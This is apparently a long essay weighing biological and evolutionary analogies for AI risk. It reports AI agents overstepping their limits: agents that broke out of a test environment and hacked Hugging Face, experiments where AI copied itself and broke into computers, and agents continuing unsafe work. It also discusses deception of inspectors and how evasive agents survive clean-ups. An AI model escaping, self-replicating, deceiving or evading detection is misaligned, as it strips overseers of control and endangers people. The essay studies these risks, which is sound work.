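In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked what would happen once AI systems' components, learning rules and conditions of use could evolve. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems multiply in an open environment and success means spreading. They expect open environments to reliably produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems.

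Researchers already breed AI systems. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* (The Brighter Side of News) lists some of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder improves the instructions that people give to language models by repeatedly varying and selecting them. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to an ecosystem. It takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Through this process, the agents also become better at modifying agents. Boudry objects that people still choose the tests. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that testing a complex system's behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

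They also doubt that breeders of AI would stay in control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers selected animals for traits that had no bearing on human control, such as milk yield. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them or escape.

Such systems could also evolve faster than organisms. Organisms generally don't pass on traits they acquire during their lives, but an AI system can pass on what it has learned, for instance as an adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model). Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. An AI system can also gain an ability by adopting working code from a public library, without waiting for a chance mutation. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria that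 take up resistance genes from other lineages.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model how much difference inheritance of this kind would make. In each generation one of two actions succeeds, and only the individuals that chose it reproduce. Action A succeeds with probability p, and the members of a lineage choose it with probability f. Compared with the best possible lineage, this one loses growth in each generation at the rate

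p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The loss is zero when f equals p. Suppose the environment changes so that p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while nearly everyone still chooses A only 20% of the time. A rare lineage that already chooses A 80% of the time quadruples relative to the rest whenever A succeeds and shrinks to a quarter whenever A fails. If it starts at one in a million, it takes about 17 generations on average to catch up, and a rarer lineage takes longer. Individuals that learn and pass on what they learn can adapt without a rare, lucky lineage taking over. If learning works well enough, those that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt even faster.

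This supports the idea that a badly adapted AI population would not stay that way for long. But Lo and Zhao also show that it could if the agents judge their variants by the wrong test. The agents then converge on the wrong behaviour while their scores improve, and trying more variants only speeds this up. Natural selection acts on real results and can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. A fast learner could therefore be badly adapted and look successful, which gives some theoretical support to the overshoot argument's weakest premise, that success appears before the damage does.

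### Parasites in Tierra

Much of the evidence that selfish behaviour appears without anyone designing it comes from Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Thomas Ray built more than thirty years ago. Short programs copied themselves, with occasional mutations, and competed for memory and processor time. Ray set them no task. One ancestor gave rise to tens of thousands of different self-copying programs. Some were parasites, which skipped the demanding work of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts immune to the parasites then appeared, followed by parasites that got round the immunity and hyper-parasites that exploited other parasites. According to The Brighter Side of News, cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats then invaded them.

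None of these programs could plan, so Tierra is strong evidence that exploitation doesn't require intelligence. It doesn't tell us much about whether AI agents would ever reach the stage where exploitation evolves, because Ray designed the first program to copy itself and gave it a world suited to copying. The programs also exploited one another, not people. Among AI agents, a parasite might steal computing time from other agents and so weaken the population that people feared.

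In a more recent experiment, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote a "genome", a set of instructions for building and training an offspring. The offspring then wrote the genome out again. Mutations passed from one generation to the next, and selection improved the copying. But a lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving because it has no variation left, so this kind of evolution may limit itself. Agents that rewrote their own instructions on purpose would not have that limit.

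Müller and colleagues make more cautious claims about present AI systems than about future ones. According to a summary in The Brighter Side of News, they accept that people still maintain AI systems, that experiments in open-ended self-improvement remain inside closed test environments, and that catastrophe is less likely in the breeder scenario.

### How partial control selects for resistance

An antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues expect the same of any imperfect attempt to contain evolving AI, because the agents that survive will be those best able to evade it. Suppose a million agents are loose on the internet, and 100 have an inherited trick for avoiding detection. Each round of a clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary agents but only 10% of the resistant ones.

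| Round | Resistant agents left | Other agents left | Resistant share | Share of all agents removed this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | – |
| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 45% | 98% |
| 3 | 73 | 1 | 99% | 59% |
| 4 | 66 | 0 | 100% | 11% |

Two rounds of clean-up reduce a million agents to 181, but nearly half of those left are resistant. By the fourth round, the same method removes only about one agent in ten.

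So far no agent has copied itself, and removal alone has made a very rare trait almost universal. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* show more generally that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce. Without copying, though, the resistant agents dwindle too, and after 44 rounds fewer than one would be left on average. The danger depends on whether the survivors copy themselves between rounds. If each makes one copy, the resistant agents multiply by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per round, and after 16 rounds there are more than a million.

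The trick must also pass to the copies. If all the agents are identical and 1% survive a sweep by luck, perhaps because their machines were switched off, the next sweep will catch 99% of those too. A small population may also contain no resistant agents. If one agent in 10,000 is resistant, a population of 1,000 has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing one, so an early clean-up is much safer than a late one. Defenders could also use two unrelated methods at once. If one agent in 10,000 can evade each method, and the two tricks occur independently, only one in 100 million can evade both. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together for this reason.

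Agents that learn would undermine some of these defences. An agent might notice that its neighbours have vanished, work out why and change its habits, so resistance could appear in a population that had none at the start. A single discovery, such as how to read the defenders' messages, could also defeat two methods that seemed unrelated.

Müller and colleagues conclude that people need central control over AI reproduction, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that this control must be "absolute and complete". Their proposals include requiring human approval before a system deploys itself and treating adapters and merged models like genetic material, with checks on their origin. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to ask of each deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" An assessor would check whether the system can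 start new instances, preserve its memories or code in them, and vary what it passes on. They would also check for pressures that favour some variants and for access to outside tools such as cloud computers.

Hendrycks is less demanding and thinks a stack of imperfect safety measures could work, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Arithmetic partly supports this. If agents double between rounds, any method that removes more than half of every variant in each round will eventually eliminate them all. Smallpox was eradicated even though vaccinators never reached everyone. But the method must also remove more than half of any variant nobody has encountered yet, which is the best reason to stop AI systems from reproducing at all.

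### Replacement or collapse

Hendrycks would regard bad adaptation in an AI population as a passing stage, as would Müller and colleagues, whereas in the overshoot argument it lasts until the crash. Which view is right depends on whom a mistake harms, and when. An agent that is careless about detection suffers immediately and alone, so selection can remove its lineage within a few rounds. When agents drain a shared stock, as in the earlier example, the harm comes late and falls on everyone, so selection has little chance to favour agents that use less.

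A population could therefore become expert at evading defenders yet remain as badly prepared for scarcity as the reindeer of St Matthew. Evading them would even make overshoot more likely, because it would remove a check on growth. Müller and colleagues come close to this point in the HUN-REN announcement, where they warn that AI and people share resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. Overshoot, the danger in the first view, would then be caused by the well-adapted agents of the second.

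The order could also be reversed, with a crude early population crashing and a few survivors starting a better-adapted one. Myxoma virus did roughly this in Australia, but the reindeer had almost no males left to start again. Software could recover even if every running agent failed, because a stored copy of the model and some notes about what went wrong could be enough to start again years later. People could use those years to close the routes that the first agents had taken, but the second population might not use the same ones.

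## Third view: AI is bred by people, and most species coexist

Writers who hold the third view think AI is being selected much as spaniels were, because people still decide which AI systems to copy and mostly choose useful, obedient ones. They think this comparison is a better guide than the second view, which holds that selection favours AI systems that look after themselves. Other writers argue from ecology that powerful species usually live alongside weaker ones, so even AI that escaped human control would probably not wipe people out.

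### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophy paper that appeared online in 2024, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Breeders of many kinds of dog favoured gentle, obedient animals, and people killed dogs that attacked them or prevented those dogs from breeding. The resulting dogs were close to the opposite of selfish. Boudry and Friederich conclude that selfishness is the usual result only under blind selection, in which an animal that takes care of itself leaves more young.

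Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. AI systems qualify because people control how new models are made. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild against other language models. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed them to kill, just as some people breed vicious dogs.

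In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) notes that breeding never fully removed animals' wild instincts. After thousands of years on farms, cattle still kick and struggle when they are in distress. AI has no wild ancestor, so he thinks developers could aim for systems without any trace of a self-preservation instinct. That may be hard, because language models learn from the writing of people, who do have that instinct. Boudry himself says elsewhere that the models reproduce human "foibles and inner demons" from this text.

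Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between breeding and natural selection. He argued that people often have much less power to select in practice than they do formally, and that a developer who selects an AI system for competitiveness favors the same traits natural selection would. So the dispute is about whether developers can select against selfishness and stay competitive.

Boudry and Friederich think they can, because other industries became safer under competition. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines, and regulators investigate crashes. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards.

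These examples support a narrower claim, that people choose safer products when they would bear the harm themselves. Airline passengers risk their own lives, so their choices favour safety. In Hendrycks's example of the careless company, the firm profits from an agent that breaks the law without getting caught, and the harm falls on strangers. Nuclear power is a closer match, since an accident harms the neighbours too, but Boudry attributes much of its safety to public fear of radiation and the strict rules that followed. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor has a few well-understood ways to fail, while a general-purpose AI system has too many to list, and its engineers understand it far less well.

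Another worry is that an AI system could work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with a motive to pretend must already be selfish, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and correcting it.

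A small example supports Boudry and Friederich up to a point. Suppose developers test 1,000 candidate systems, of which 100 disobey openly and 10 disobey only when nobody is watching. The tests eliminate the 100, and the share that disobey secretly rises only from 1% to 1.1%, because the tests can't detect secret disobedience and so don't select for or against it. Those systems would become dominant only if they also scored better, which they might if cheating raised their scores. Selfish aims could also arise in some other way, such as by accident during training. Boudry and Friederich don't rule that out, but they say it wouldn't be a Darwinian danger.

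Boudry and Friederich also think that natural selection no longer has much influence when developers copy one another's ideas so freely that AI lineages mix. This point is weaker, because bacteria also take genes from other lineages, and natural selection still made them resistant to antibiotics.

Both sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call it a grave danger if superintelligent systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources. They add that selection might not be blind even then, because intelligent systems could plan their own successors. Boudry says that he came away from the work taking evolution more seriously as a route to catastrophe, and that Friederich came away taking it less seriously but still fearing other routes.

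A reader of Boudry suggests that feral AI would at least start out tame, since feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. How long it stayed tame would depend on how fast the agents copied themselves. If one agent in a million lost its restraint and its descendants multiplied twice as fast as the others, they would be in the majority after 20 rounds of copying. Twenty generations take decades for dogs, but would take about three weeks for agents that copied themselves daily.

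### The exchange of 2026

Boudry used these arguments against the evolvable AI paper in a long essay and then in a shorter letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the paper. Its authors replied to the letter on 2 July 2026, so their silence on a point made only in the essay isn't a concession. Boudry answered the reply in *What Does AI Want?*. Everyone involved wants to keep self-replicating agents from being let loose, but they disagree about how close that danger is and whether AI being bred by people offers much protection from it.

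Anyone can download an openly released model, change it and pass it on. Müller and colleagues argued that with so many people shaping which versions spread, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that husbandry has always involved many people making separate choices. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a common plan, often without meaning to, and dog breeders with different tastes produced very different dogs. He thinks having many selectors makes it less likely that all AI systems will turn out selfish. The July reply does not address this point.

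Boudry is right that choices by many people are still choices, but users may agree on the trait that matters. People who want agents for very different jobs might all prefer one that finishes the work without refusing or asking permission, which would push every lineage in the same direction. A dog breeder can end a bad line by not breeding from it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded. As a partial remedy, Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep records of each agent's lineage, including its instructions, memories and merged models, and release only signed versions that they could later revoke. Users of revocable agents would be much more like a community of breeders.

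Some of those users will have bad intentions. Müller and colleagues warned that even if AI companies select for docility, online platforms may select for systems that hold people's attention or get past filters, and adversaries may select for systems that are good at attacking. Boudry replies that the harm then comes from human purposes, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. That answers the claim that the selection is blind, but it doesn't make the systems less dangerous. A criminal who keeps whichever agents survive each clean-up is breeding agents that are hard to remove, which blind selection would also favour.

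Boudry also disputes the evolvable AI paper's claim that breeding for intelligence weakens human control. He objects that people have improved chess computers for decades, far past the best human players, without making them harder to control. In a brief reply, Müller and colleagues repeat their claim that usefulness trades off against controllability, but they don't discuss chess.

They could have said that chess is a poor test, because a chess program's skill is useless for anything else, while an agent that can find flaws in software could also use that skill to get out of a locked-down computer. Boudry's distinction between being able to escape and wanting to is still sound, but an agent may need very little desire to escape before it does. A reader of Boudry raises the case of agents running on OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company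 that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that people had set them, and they didn't need an evolved drive to survive in order to break out.

Boudry accepts Müller and colleagues' argument that judging AI systems only by their behaviour is risky, but says breeders worked that way for millennia without knowing anything about genes. His paper with Friederich gives an example of how this could go wrong, in which potato varieties turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

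Breeders could tolerate such surprises because a bad potato harmed only the people who ate it. Software spreads faster and further. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 test runs have about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. Once people use it ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Whether anyone can correct it after that depends on how bad the first few failures are, which we can't predict from dog breeding.

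The disagreement about deception is partly about what the word means. For Boudry, deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction, even in a moth that doesn't know about the false pattern on its wings. A language model doesn't gain offspring by lying, so he thinks it only appears to deceive, a behavior it picked up from human writing. He also expects developers to train this behavior away wherever they find it. Müller and colleagues care more about the effect. They argue that deception gives an AI system leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that the system could use this leverage to gain the ability to copy itself. Their argument doesn't depend on the lie serving the system's own interests, because a false report that persuades an inspector has the same effect either way. But Boudry is right that selection won't make each generation better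 at deceiving people if deception doesn't help a system leave more copies.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution didn't produce this behaviour but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry doesn't discuss the experiments in his answer, although they bear directly on his claim that AI is still fully domesticated. He says that a language model left alone will "just sit there impassively". That is true of a model waiting for a question, but not of an agent that someone has already set to work.

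The most important argument that Müller and colleagues don't respond to is Boudry's comparison with computer viruses. Boudry expects feral AI to be very hard to eliminate, but he expects a long arms race rather than a takeover. Viruses and worms have circulated since the 1980s, some of them built to rewrite their own code, and defenders have kept catching up before they infected every computer. He thinks obedient AI systems would hunt down feral ones in the same way.

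Boudry's own work contains a good response. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because nothing makes them vary. The decades of stalemate were therefore mostly between human programmers, and we can learn little from them about software that adapts by itself. The argument then depends on the defenders having AI systems at least as good as the escaped ones, which could well be true. As another reader of Boudry notes, every processor belongs to someone who wants to use it, and an agent would struggle to hide the theft of enough computing power to improve itself. The defenders are less certain to have systems as good if the escaped agents are copies of the best model anyone has.

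### What the precautionary principle adds

Müller and colleagues open their reply with the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, which includes the collapse of human society.

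Boudry objects that the precautionary principle covers the risks of a new technology but not the risks of going without it. During the COVID pandemic, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He takes seriously a narrower rule from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which applies only to catastrophic and irreversible risks. But he doubts that AI experts are the right judges of those risks, because what it means for a system to have goals is partly a question for biology and psychology. He makes this complaint although the team he is criticizing includes two evolutionary biologists.

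The precautionary principle adds little where the parties already agree. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and most users would lose nothing from it. The principle would matter more for the "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research calls for. That could mean an end to openly released models, which many people use harmlessly. The quoted Rio wording doesn't settle whether such control would be worth that loss, because it covers only cost-effective measures. It also doesn't go as far as planning for the worst case.

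They also disagreed over the phrase "Wuhan moment", which the evolvable AI paper had used for a possible AI catastrophe. Boudry pointed out that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a vast history of evolution in the wild, which AI lacks. Müller and colleagues say they meant that people knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew them all, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble. If he is right, regulators would do better to restrict self-copying in general than to try to identify dangerous systems one by one, which is close to what his opponents want.

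### How one species ends another

The ecological argument would apply even if people lost control of AI reproduction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. Apart from extinctions caused by humans, they know of no case where a species wiped out a less intelligent one. They give an example of the opposite from the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction of three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

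They argue that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its climate or habitat, and that AI can't yet do any of these on its own. People supply its electricity, chips and networks, so it isn't a competitor. It can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build and how to power them. AI could do without people only if machines ran everything from mines and shipping to power stations and chip factories, and people would have a chance to intervene at each step towards that. Until then, a superintelligence would presumably see that it needs people and try to preserve them.

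This is a strong argument against sudden extinction by a clever AI system, but a much weaker one against the overshoot described in the first view. The Devonian plants helped make the world unlivable for most other species without planning or wanting to. A population can also destroy what it depends on, as the reindeer of St Matthew Island did when they overgrazed the lichen they needed. A single far-sighted AI system might spare people because it needed them, but when many agents each work on their own task, none of them makes that decision for the group.

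Competition for resources may also start before machines run the economy. People and AI agents already use the same electricity and computing power. For now, people decide who gets how much, and agents would become rivals only if they took more than people allowed. That could do serious harm, though far less than extinction.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

A related argument is based on how species with conflicting interests usually coexist. Some benefit each other, which biologists call mutualism. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. In turn, the monkeys' presence helps the wolves find rodents. Other species avoid each other. Swimmers stay away from jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them. Most species ignore each other, as people ignore plankton.

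In a parable that accompanies the argument, some bees in 10,000 BC notice that humans are becoming more powerful and urge the hive to devote much of its effort to guarding against them. The bees are right that there is some danger, but they overlook pollination, which eventually gives people a reason to protect bees. Similarly, a powerful AI system might find people useful for their senses, their hands or their knowledge, or might leave them alone in case they became useful later.

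Bees were lucky that they were already pollinating flowers long before farmers needed them to. Nobody can be sure that people would have anything comparable to offer an AI system that could do every job better and more cheaply. Counting today's relationships between species also makes coexistence look safer than it is, because the count leaves out every species that a newcomer has already eliminated. And being ignored is safe only for species that aren't in the way. As proponents of this view admit, many rainforest animals lost their homes to people who had no interest in them.

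Its other main step is that greater ability gives no reason to expect more conquest, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier too. This doesn't follow, because reducing the effort for every option by the same proportion can change which one is best. Suppose that removing people would take an AI system 100 units of effort and gain it 50 units of resources, while avoiding them would take 10 and gain 20. Avoidance then has a net gain of 10, and removal a net loss of 50. If greater ability cuts the effort for both to a tenth, avoidance has a net gain of 19 and removal 40. If removal gained the system much less, avoidance would still be better, so the result depends on what the system stands to gain.

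Mutualism usually takes time to evolve as well. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes how people and AI devices could become partners that selection acts on as a unit. Their interactions would have to affect how well people survive and reproduce, and parents would have to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. The copying is technically easy, but this evolution would happen at the pace of human generations, and a population of agents could turn over thousands of times before one child grew up. People could adapt much faster through laws and habits than through their genes.

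A partnership can also become one-sided. *Pan-Evo*, a 2024 review of how information evolves, suggests that people who leave more and more tasks to AI might gradually lose the mental abilities they no longer use. It adds that the genetic part of this change could take thousands of generations. But people could become dependent on AI within a single generation if they lose skills or their workplaces close, and this would weaken their bargaining position just as AI systems came to rely on them less.

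Many partnerships between species last because each side can punish the other for cheating. Soybeans house bacteria in their roots in exchange for nitrogen, and when the bacteria stop supplying it, the plant reduces their oxygen. People can similarly cut off an agent on a rented server by closing the account. They can't cut off an agent on a stolen machine until they discover it, and until then it gets electricity whether or not it is useful to them.

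## Fourth view: biological comparisons mislead about AI

People can reject biological comparisons and still think AI is dangerous. Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, rejects the comparison with biorisk (natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and biological weapons) largely because it makes AI look easier to manage than it is. He accepts that the two share some features but finds the differences "much more compelling".

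### Manheim's case

Manheim begins by comparing attack surfaces, the places where something can do damage. A pathogen attacks the bodies of its hosts. Human bodies change little and have had a very long time to adapt to infection, and researchers study them intensively. AI could also do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy, courts and politics, and few of those systems are known to be robust.

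He then compares the defences against biological and AI risks. He puts spending on global health at tens of trillions of dollars a year, which must include ordinary medical care, and notes that governments have redirected much of it during pandemics. Decades of effort have made laboratory accidents rarer, and a treaty bans biological weapons. He counted at most a few thousand people working on AI risks, perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars in annual spending, and no international law against developing dangerous AI systems.

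Biology and AI also have different safety standards. Rules require people to report certain diseases to well-known national and international bodies, while in 2024 it was unclear what AI firms should report or to whom. Researchers who handle pathogens also accept safety rules because the rules protect them, whereas an AI researcher who skips a test runs no comparable risk.

Some of this is out of date. The EU's AI Act, whose effect Manheim called unclear, now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has published an account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Differences in money and law can shrink as institutions change, but the difference in attack surface would remain. None of these differences weakens the overshoot argument, since they all suggest that AI would be harder to defend against than a disease.

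Manheim worries that policymakers who compare AI to biological threats will also copy the remedies for those threats. He says that comparisons with biorisk have already directly inspired policies, and he strongly opposes the general claim that AI needs to be regulated as pathogens are. Rules for handling a known germ work because a laboratory can identify the germ and follow a tested procedure. Regulators who applied those rules to AI would be assuming that developers have tested safeguards, which they don't. He doesn't object to narrower comparisons, such as the argument that AI progress is exponential and that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early. This is similar to the overshoot argument's claim about growth.

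In the comments on Manheim's essay, one reader objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim answered that other hosts, much like people, are static and well adapted. This overlooks European rabbits, which were not at all adapted to myxoma virus. Another reader doubted that anyone understands the immune system well, saying that an immunologist would need laboratory tests and then trials to tell whether a new vaccine will make the body attack itself. Manheim replied that medicine at least has accepted ways of finding out, even if they are expensive, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

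The most damaging objection came from a commenter named Steve, who denied that two things can be alike or unalike overall. He gave the example that he and Manheim have very similar anatomy but probably quite different taste in films. He argued that a difference matters only if it defeats the particular point someone is using the comparison to make. Manheim was willing to soften his title to "Biorisk is Often an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk", but he maintained that, in his experience, people either draw the comparison carefully and discuss the differences or draw it badly and mislead others.

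Manheim may be right about the quality of public debate, but Steve's rule is the one to use for testing an argument. Philosophers of science have worked out that rule in more detail.

### How to judge an analogy

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of a comparison into positive, negative and neutral analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them with a model that treats the molecules of a gas as billiard balls. Both have mass, so mass is part of the positive analogy. Colour is part of the negative analogy because only the balls have it. The neutral analogy covers whatever nobody has settled yet, such as whether molecules and balls present the same size of target when they collide.

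Neutral analogies are useful because they suggest what to investigate, and the results can support or undermine the comparison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

Counting similarities and subtracting differences is not a reliable way to test an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a deliberately absurd example. If one swan is the same colour as a second, and the second is the same colour as a third, then the first is the same colour as the third. The same logic applies to lines of the same length. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody should expect lines of the same length to do so, because the similarity, though real, has nothing to do with flocking.

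Hesse therefore required a causal link between the features two things share and the further feature being inferred. The two things must also have no known difference in anything essential to that link. Scientists once thought of heat as a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones. That comparison failed when experiments showed that heat can turn into work, so the amount of heat, unlike the amount of a fluid, isn't conserved.

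Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, asks that an argument from analogy show a clear connection between the features of the familiar case and give some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new one. A single critical difference defeats the argument, however many similarities remain. The connection need not be a mechanism. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared a dozen other properties with the electricity in his laboratory, though he knew of no mechanism that tied those properties to points. But the claims about plagues and invasions are causal, so they need a mechanism that works in both biology and AI.

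John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each inference depends on facts about the particular case. Heat, for example, looked very much like a fluid until new experiments showed that it wasn't. For Bartha, even a good analogy shows only that a conclusion is plausible enough to take seriously. On either view, anyone who wants to know whether AI agents would behave like rabbits or viruses has to look at how the agents multiply, change and stop.

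### AI beside a pathogen and an introduced species

The table compares AI agents with both kinds of organism. The last column gives the part of the overshoot argument that depends most on each feature.

| Feature | Pathogen | Introduced species | AI agents | AI fits | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | An infected host | One animal or plant | A running agent or an affected session | Both | Growth past the limit |
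| Copying | Needs a host | Reproduces by itself | Needs someone's computer | Pathogen | Ability to multiply |
| Inheritance | Genes | Genes and some habits | Weights, instructions, notes, ideas | Pathogen, in part | Ability to multiply |
| Variation | Mostly random | Mostly random | Often deliberate | Neither | Reward before damage |
| Host | A living body | None | A computer, with people nearby | Both, in part | Harm to people |
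| Limits on numbers | Susceptible hosts | Food, space, enemies | Machines, money, access | Both | Growth past the limit |
| Immune system | Immune cells with memory | Predators, diseases, rivals | Patches, bans, monitoring | Neither | Few checks on growth |
| Generation time | Often days | Weeks to years | Minutes for agents, months for new models | Neither | Harm before correction |
| Planning | None | Little | Some | Neither | Growth past the limit |

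Biologists choose what counts as an individual to suit their purpose. Epidemiologists usually count infected people rather than the virus particles inside them, while ecologists studying reindeer count each animal. Crawley and Tanaka count agents roughly as an ecologist would. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, follow sessions that have taken up an unsafe plan, which is more like counting disease cases. Either unit works if it is used consistently. If 10,000 agents run from one model file, a study of theft would count one file, while a study of electricity use would count 10,000 agents.

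The arithmetic of population growth needs only additions and losses, so it applies to AI whichever unit people choose to count. Hesse called this kind of resemblance a formal analogy. For example, one equation describes both a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit. But people can't use the growth equation to predict anything about AI until someone measures how fast agents start and stop, and they can't substitute the rates for reindeer.

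Agents most resemble viruses in how they copy themselves. A virus needs a cell to copy it, and an agent needs a computer that people built and power. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured a rise in self-replication capability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts. In viruses, the ability to spread and the tendency to do so go together, because strains that didn't spread left no descendants. An AI agent can have the ability without the tendency. The biology therefore supports the claim that something can multiply while depending on outside machinery, but it gives no reason to expect agents to try.

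Inheritance is more complicated because an agent can pass something on without making another agent. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, points out that official reports don't suggest the agents in the Hugging Face attack started full copies of themselves. He thinks it more plausible that ideas spread, as agents that had gone astray used message boards and visible successes to win over others. Wu and colleagues cite investigators' figures of roughly 1,200 participants on the unauthorised board and about 700 agents in the attack. Nobody has established how so many agents came to use the same board. If they found it independently, there was less contagion than one might infer from these figures.

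Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents take up an unsafe plan. In normal versions of 20 tasks, agents took a prohibited action 0–5% of the time. The experimenters then inserted a record of unsafe work already under way, written by a modified model, and told the agents to continue. The rate rose to 40–95%, depending on the setup, which was 5–45 percentage points higher than when the experimenters asked directly for the same harm. This is good evidence that agents that rarely begin unsafe work themselves will often continue it. But the experimenters supplied the unsafe record, and they didn't observe the behavior spreading from agent to agent.

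*Mind Viruses* (2026) studied beliefs, goals and actions that agents persuade one another to adopt, and called them "a real but currently limited threat". Such ideas fit the comparison with infection well, but not the overshoot argument, because an idea can spread to every agent on a network without increasing the number of agents. The agents would behave differently, perhaps dangerously, but they would use no more resources unless the idea led them to start new agents or to consume more themselves.

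Unlike pathogens and invasive species, AI agents can change without waiting for chance mutations. Wu and colleagues use "mutation" for a session that goes off course while its model's weights stay fixed. When the session ends, the change is lost unless a file or another agent has preserved it. People can also intervene between versions, which is why *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025) calls the comparison between AI and invading aliens flawed.

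Chassang's simulation shows what deliberate variation could do. AI farmers grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and decide how much beer to give to people and how much to spend on more farms. Each farmer follows a short written constitution and revises it between rounds based on the results. A farmer that gives away half its beer has half as much to spend on growth as one that keeps it all.

Simple generosity soon disappeared from the simulated population. Farmers that also refused to trade with selfish ones kept giving for longer, but their generosity eventually disappeared too. The best results came from farmers that shared and enforced sharing only when enough others did the same. In this game, success brings its reward before people feel the loss, as the overshoot argument requires. But Chassang built that reward into the rules, so the simulation shows what would follow from it but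 not whether real agents would face it.

A pathogen lives in the host it harms, but an AI agent runs on a computer, and the people it might harm are more like the native species on an island with a new predator. Introduced species are therefore a better guide than plagues to the claim that people would suffer before the agent population failed. Manheim's point about the attack surface is also relevant, because the damage could come through any system that people share with the agents. The virulence trade-off would protect people only where harming them left the agents with fewer machines.

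The plague and invasive species comparisons each describe some of the limits on the growth of AI agents. A machine whose owner has fixed the flaw is like an immune host, while electricity and processors are more like food. But people can raise the limits by building data centres or lower them by cutting off access, whereas nobody planted more lichen for the reindeer. The claim that agents would outgrow their environment therefore applies only where they use up a resource faster than people replace it, or where the signs of shortage arrive late.

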